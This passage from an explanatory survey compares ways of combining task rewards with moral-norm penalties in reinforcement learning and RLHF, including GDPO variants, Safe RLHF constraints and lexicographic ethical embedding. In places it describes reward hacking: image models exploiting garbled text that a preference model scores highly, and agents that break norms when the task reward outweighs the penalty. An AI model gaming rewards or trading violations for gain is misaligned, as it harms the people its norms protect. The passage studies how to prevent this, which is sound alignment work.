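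If each answer independently has a 1% chance of breaking a norm, about 15% of groups of 16 contain both answers that break it and answers that follow it. The norm then supplies about 15% as much signal as a task reward that varies in every group, and this share shrinks further as the model learns to comply.

Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA, gives a reward more weight when it varies in fewer groups. In this example, the weight on the norm would be about 2.6, unless their cap on the weights reduced it. Models trained with DARA learned the output format in 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, and the final results were similar to GDPO's. The main version increases only positive scores, because Zheng and colleagues didn't want to punish correct but overlong answers more heavily. If one answer in the group violated the norm, this version would raise the other answers'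 scores from +0.25 to about +0.65 and leave the violator's at −3.75.

Zhai and colleagues list several other amendments to GDPO. None of them was designed for moral norms, and they would treat a rarely broken norm very differently:

| Method | What it changes | Consequence for a rarely broken norm |
|---|---|---|
| DARA | More weight if the reward varies in few groups | More weight |
| SA-MRPO | Less weight as the reward nears its maximum | Less weight |
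| DVAO | Weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation in the group | The scale of the penalty matters again |
| SAW | Weight proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean | Depends on where zero is |
| GD²PO | Drops answers whose standardized scores have opposite signs | Drops answers that gain by violating |

The last column is inferred from the methods' rules, not from tests. DVAO multiplies each standardized score by the number GDPO divided it by, which restores the original differences. SAW would give a norm with 99% compliance a weight of about 0.1 if compliance scores 1 and violation scores 0, but if they score 0 and −1, the ratio is about 10 in magnitude. GD²PO would discard helpful answers that break the norm, which are the ones that most need correcting.

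### Gates and vetoes

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built an image-generation system that restricts when each reward applies. It standardizes three rewards, which measure whether people like the image, whether it contains what the user asked for, and whether it leaves out what the user didn't want. A *gate* turns off the third reward unless the prompt calls for strict adherence, because adding flowers to an Impressionist country road, for example, is a legitimate choice.

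The system also has detectors for known tricks, such as adding garbled text that the preference model scores highly. Each detector acts as a *veto*. If it finds a trick, the image loses any positive preference score; otherwise, the score stays the same. The image model therefore can't earn reward by satisfying the detectors. After training, one of the image models gained 69 points on a leaderboard where people compare images without knowing which model made them. That gain reflects the whole system, including a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

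With a veto, developers don't have to choose a penalty size, but the amount a violation can lose is still limited. An image with a preference score of +2 loses 2 points, while one with a score of −1 loses nothing. The veto also doesn't change the other rewards, so an image that uses a trick can still have a positive total if it follows the prompt unusually well. This is reasonable for garbled text, but for a serious norm, a developer would probably want the veto to cover the whole advantage.

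### Assigning the penalty to the relevant words

GRPO and GDPO apply an answer's advantage to every token in it. If an answer is excellent except for one sentence that reveals someone's address, the penalty also falls on the good sentences, and a high task score can outweigh the penalty even in the sentence with the address.

MRTPO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, assigns each reward to the tokens it concerns. It runs the model over its own answer twice, once with the information that the reward's checker uses and once without it. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs receive more of that reward's advantage, but the average advantage over the answer stays the same.

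On database queries, MRTPO reached 68.6% and 73.2% accuracy with two models, compared with 67.3% and 71.6% for GDPO. The gain disappeared when Zhai and colleagues shuffled the token weights within each answer, which is good evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer. Zhai and colleagues tested rewards that a program can check and left rewards judged by a language model to future work, so it is unknown whether the method can locate a breach of a moral norm. MRTPO also wouldn't correct the exchange rate, because it starts from the same standardized scores as GDPO.

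### Objections and replies

Verma (2026), a practitioner, makes the most direct criticism in *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a search agent with five rewards and tried four versions of per-reward standardization. None beat a baseline that added the rewards first and gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards: an agent that searches well also tends to support its answers better and to spend more, so the separate signals partly cancel.

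This is weak evidence against GDPO. Verma describes the method as a separate design from NVIDIA's and does not mention standardizing over the batch. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without that step. One of the four runs also ran out of memory, and another was unstable. Verma limits the conclusion to tasks with correlated rewards.

Correlation between rewards can also be a reason to prefer GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards conflict, their sum may hardly vary within a group. GRPO then divides by a number close to zero and turns noise into large advantages. Task rewards and norm penalties often conflict in this way. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead adjusts the normalization for the correlations between rewards. It shows that this adjustment can be combined with GDPO, but doesn't claim that the combination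 is always better.

GDPO can also amplify noise when a single reward hardly varies. Suppose a learned harm model gives fifteen harmless answers a score of 0.01 and the sixteenth 0.02. After standardization, the sixteenth gets −3.75, the same value it would get if it were the only dangerous answer in the group. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent this, but it helps only if it is large compared with the noise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents a related failure in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation inflated a tiny bonus until it dominated training, and removing the division prevented the collapse.

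Researchers disagree about whether amplifying rare events is a flaw. *Beyond Variance* relies on it to learn from rare successes and failures. *TRiMS* (2026) found that it made training unstable when few answers were correct, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. With a norm penalty, this would make a violation count equally in every group of a batch, but violations would still count more in batches where they are rare.

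*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. A judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, and an answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The developers set a weight for each criterion. With 16 answers and a judge that picks at random between equally good ones, answers that follow a norm would score about 0.53 higher on average than answers that violate it, whether one answer violates it or eight do. The gap would be the same for the insult and the nerve agent.

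## Setting a limit or an order instead of a price

With a fixed trade-off weight, an agent will break any norm if the task reward is large enough. A designer who finds that unacceptable can limit how much the agent may violate the norm. The designer can also rank the norm above the task, so that task reward matters only when choosing between policies that respect the norm equally well.

Both ideas are common. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that some researchers treat ethics as one more reward to maximize, while others only penalize unethical behaviour, an approach the review classes as constrained reinforcement learning. It recommends that researchers accept that these techniques are useful and study how to represent ethics in them.

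### A budget for violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its task return while keeping its expected violation cost at or below a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \le d$$

The cost is the norm penalty with its sign reversed, so violations have positive costs. Algorithms usually solve this problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ:

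$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The agent improves its policy on the task reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it if the average is below. Training therefore finds the multiplier λ, which is the trade-off weight between reward and cost.

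Suppose the delivery robot passes ten garden shortcuts a day, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. Each trespass has a cost of 1, and the limit is three a day. The robot does best by taking the shortcuts worth 8, 9 and 10 points, so λ settles between 7 and 8. Nobody chose that exchange rate. It follows from the limit and from the shortcuts on offer, and it changes if they do:

| Value of the ten shortcuts | Trespasses at a fixed weight of 7.5 | Trespasses with a limit of 3 | Multiplier |
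|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 point | 0 | 3 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 1 to 10 points | 3 | 3 | 7 to 8 |
| 10 to 100 points | 10 | 3 | 70 to 80 |

The limit holds however much reward the robot could gain by trespassing. But it also lets the robot trespass to gain 0.8 points, which the fixed weight would prevent, and on a route with only two shortcuts the multiplier falls to zero and trespassing carries no penalty. An allowance like this makes sense for wear on a lawn but much less sense for injuries, since nobody wants a robot to use up a quota of injuries.

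The scale of the penalty drops out if the limit changes with it. For any positive number c,

$$\lambda\big(J_{\text{cost}} - d\big) = \frac{\lambda}{c}\big(c\,J_{\text{cost}} - c\,d\big)$$

Multiplying both the cost and the limit d by c therefore divides the multiplier λ by c and leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. If each trespass has a cost of 10 and the limit is 30, the robot takes the same three shortcuts and λ settles between 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying the task reward by ten makes λ ten times larger and doesn't change the robot's behaviour either.

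If an engineer multiplies the cost by ten and leaves the limit d at 3, however, the robot can trespass only about once every three days. The designer now has to choose a limit instead of a weight. When every violation has a cost of 1, the limit is a rate, such as three trespasses a day, and people can argue about whether that is too many. But if the limit is 3 on the average output of a learned cost model, people can't interpret it until someone measures how often an agent at that limit breaks the norm.

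### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when one ranking covered both.

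The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. In its training loss, each label counts as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of 0 and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. The model therefore gives an answer with a cost of 2 an 88% chance of being unsafe. The labels thus give the cost a meaningful zero, which a plain Bradley-Terry score lacks, and tie its scale to the probability that an answer is unsafe.

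Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. This lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0, even though the tenth answer is almost certainly unsafe according to the cost model. Making the other nine even blander would lower the average further. The same average cost can therefore occur with very different rates of harmful answers, although Dai and colleagues describe the limit as a control on their probability.

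Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, the model gave harmful answers to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round onward the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model fail and added them to the training data.

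A better test of the multiplier is Dai and colleagues' comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The high and low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the improvements as smaller than with Safe RLHF. This is slightly puzzling because, in theory, the best policy under a constraint is also the best policy for a weighted sum that uses the final multiplier. Perhaps a weight between the ones they tried would have done as well. Dai and colleagues instead credit the adjustment during training, which lowers the multiplier once the model is safe enough to avoid pushing harmlessness too far.

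### Giving the limit a unit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. Five answers to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer into the unsafe range because the others are safer. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their model scored it 0.05.

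Their cost model is a classifier trained only on safe or unsafe labels, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. If its probabilities are accurate, the average cost equals the share of unsafe answers, so a limit of 0.02 allows two unsafe answers in a hundred. This ties the limit to a violation rate but ignores severity, because the label is 1 for any information that could assist malicious use, whether it helps someone pick a lock or make a nerve agent.

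Pandit and colleagues also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only to the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) - d,\; 0\big)$$

They prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible helpfulness reward. With rewards from 0 to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. Multiplying the helpfulness rewards by ten would raise this to 10,000, so the required λ again depends on the scale of the task reward. In practice they use a moderate λ and don't calculate R_max, so the proof may not cover the models they trained.

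Human evaluators preferred their model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons. This doesn't settle which kind of cost model is better, because Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did.

Both methods limit an average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two successors. HC-RLHF requires the safety guarantee to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs as well as its average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

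*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that handle images, keeps the adjustable multiplier. It updates the multiplier's logarithm:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here J_C is the estimated excess over the limit and α is a learning rate. Multiplying the costs and the limit by ten doesn't change these steps if the starting multiplier is divided by ten. Multiplying the task reward by ten requires a multiplier ten times larger, which makes each step ten times larger. A larger reward scale can therefore make training less stable without changing the solution to the constrained problem.

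### The smallest weight that preserves an order

A *lexicographic order* ranks policies by norm return and uses task return only to break ties. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and several co-authors have worked since 2021 on building such an order into an ordinary sum of rewards, beginning with *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, call their method *ethical embedding*. It computes the smallest weight above which every optimal policy of the sum is also norm-optimal, and does as well on the task as any norm-optimal policy can. If π* is such a policy and ρ is any policy with a lower norm return, the weight must satisfy

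$$w > \max_\rho \frac{J_{\text{task}}(\rho) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi^*)}{J_{\text{norm}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{norm}}(\rho)}$$

The right-hand side is the largest break-even weight in the environment. If the only possible violation scores −1 and saves the delivery robot 5 task points, the weight must exceed 5. With a weight of 6, the robot keeps to the pavement. If the norm model had scored the violation −10, the weight would only have needed to exceed 0.5, and the robot would behave the same way.

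A strict order also requires less information from the data. Flawless demonstrations show that the pavement is best, which is enough for a robot that puts the norm first. The robot needs to know how the lawn compares with the flower bed only if the pavement is closed.

The guarantee holds only for the environment in which the designer computed the weight. Suppose the robot moves to a new district where a shortcut saves 12 points. At a weight of 6, trespassing gains a net 6 points, so an agent trained on the same sum will trespass. The designer intended the norm to have absolute priority, but the reward contains an exchange rate of 6 points per violation. To restore the priority, the designer has to find the new shortcut and raise the weight above 12.

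Even within one environment, the weight depends on which situations the designer includes. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied ethical embedding to an agent that should rescue people and avoid pushing them. The method returned a weight of 0.53 when the agent started only from the initial state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56.

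A game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use as their main example shows what can determine the weight. Rubbish blocks an agent's path to its destination. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Only three policies are ever optimal:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish anywhere | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
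| Avoid hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The ethical return includes a reward for using the bin, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider praiseworthy. A weight just above 5.2 is enough to protect the passer-by. The weight has to reach 7 because the last improvement in ethical return adds only 0.12 and lowers the agent's task score by 0.84 points. With a weight of 7.1, an agent trained by a standard algorithm learned to use the bin.

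### Why designers avoid an enormous weight

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, found that a large weight can hinder agents from learning their task or even prevent it. This makes it risky to choose a weight of a million to cover every case where breaking a norm would earn more reward, so they look for the lowest weight that works. They first train agents with an algorithm that follows the lexicographic order directly, then use binary search to find a weight that makes the resulting behaviour optimal for the weighted sum. This worked in a game where agents had to help one another survive. The game had more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact method.

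They could have stopped at the first step, since an agent trained directly on the order in the new district would refuse the 12-point shortcut without any weight. They convert the order into a sum because other people may later train agents in the same environment with algorithms that accept only one reward.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They proved that suitable weights exist whenever the environment has finitely many states and actions. Without this restriction, the norm loss from a violation could shrink toward zero while the task gain stayed the same, and no finite weight would make the loss outweigh the gain in every case. The method handled up to seven objectives and nearly a million states in under five hours, although the computation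 grows exponentially with the number of values.

The designer still has to choose the order. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later version of this work, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to respect safety, comfort and "achievement," their name for the task. The car's behaviour changed with the order of the three.

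### Earning back a reputation

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scales the task reward by the agent's *reputation*, a number between 0 and 1 that records how well it has followed the norms, instead of adding a separate norm penalty. The method distinguishes mandatory rules, such as speed limits, from social norms that a model learns from behaviour. If the agent chooses an action the mandatory rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent can break a social norm, but doing so lowers its reputation.

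At each step, the system gives the agent's action an alignment score δ, which is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 once the action is a distance τ from what the norms allow. It then updates the reputation w:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\; \delta_t\big\}$$

A violation lowers the agent's reputation at once, and compliance restores it gradually. The parameter α sets how fast it recovers. After a serious violation, full recovery takes 4 compliant steps at α = 10 and 45 at α = 0.1. Positive task rewards are multiplied by w and negative ones by 2 − w. When the reputation is zero, w is zero, so the agent gets nothing from positive rewards and its negative rewards double.

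Multiplying the task reward by ten also multiplies the loss from a bad reputation by ten, so the scale doesn't matter. The exchange rate depends on timing instead. In a small grid where the agent earns 100 points at its goal and loses 1 point per step, Varys and colleagues compared two routes across a lawn with a route around it:

| Steps needed to recover | Return, worst route across the lawn | Return, milder route across the lawn | Return, route around the lawn |
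|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The return on a lawn route drops sharply when the agent reaches the goal before its reputation has recovered. A trespass early in a long journey can therefore have almost no effect on the return, while the same trespass just before the goal loses the agent nearly all of the 100 points. It isn't obvious that lawn owners would see a difference between the two.

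Varys and colleagues also tested HAVA at a simulated road junction, where the social norm was to accelerate and brake as other drivers do. The agent drove too fast at α = 10 and α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 it took about 225 time steps to cross, close to the drivers' range of 217 to 225, and its driving did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.42). The agent accelerated aggressively and crossed in about 150 steps when it had only the mandatory rules, and it drove through without giving way when it had only the learned norms.

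The comparison is good evidence for keeping the two kinds of norm separate, but weaker evidence that HAVA finds the right strictness, because the researchers tried only three values of α and the "human" drivers were simulated. They suggest lowering α until the compliant policy becomes optimal. This is the same strategy as finding a large enough weight, and it could fail in the same way in a new environment with longer gaps between a violation and its reward.

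### Trivial gains

Under a strict order, the smallest improvement on the norm outweighs any loss on the task. Suppose a learned model scores one pavement route −0.001 and another −0.002, and the difference is only noise. A robot that puts the norm first will take the first route even if it adds three hours to the delivery. In the rubbish game, the agent gives up more than half of its remaining task return for the last 0.12 of ethical return.

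Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reply that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, and that for a rule like that no violation is trivial. This argument is convincing for theft, but less so for small differences in a learned score.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a more general solution by allowing some slack. The agent keeps every policy whose norm return is within ε of the best possible, then chooses the one with the highest task return. With an ε of 0.01, the robot could ignore the difference between the two pavements. Unlike a fixed limit, slack always leaves at least one policy to choose from, because it is measured from the best norm return the agent can achieve. But ε is in the units of the norm penalty, so if someone multiplies the penalty by 100 without changing ε, the robot takes the three-hour detour again.

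### Importance that changes with the situation

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer ranked values to the Pac-Man system's blend of game and norm, because separate moral rewards can represent different moral reasons. But they object that a fixed order makes one reason more important than another in every situation. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. But if the child would only get wet shoes and the promise was to drive the friend to hospital, most people would keep the promise, while an agent that always ranks the child's welfare first would break it.

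Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that achievement belongs among the moral values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require at least one value to rank above achievement, but they allow achievement to rank above other values. When it does, Knoks and Slavkovik argue, the agent will sometimes choose what serves its own goal over what is morally better.

A designer could answer the first objection by making the rewards depend on the situation, such as by scoring a broken promise at zero when a life is in danger. The order would stay fixed while its effect varied. But someone would have to foresee the exceptions, and learned norms were meant to remove that need. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that people often prioritize values differently in different applications, which suggests choosing a separate order for each application. This would help a designer who builds both a delivery robot and a nursing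 robot, but not one whose single robot faces both the drowning child and the wet shoes.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping strict priority only for norms that are never negotiable. A filter would first remove the actions that break them. A "context router" would then choose between a policy that favours consistent character and one that favours good outcomes, learning when to switch by interacting with other agents. They present this as a conceptual framework and have not tested it. They also leave open whether such a system would still end up reducing all its ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that this may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning itself.
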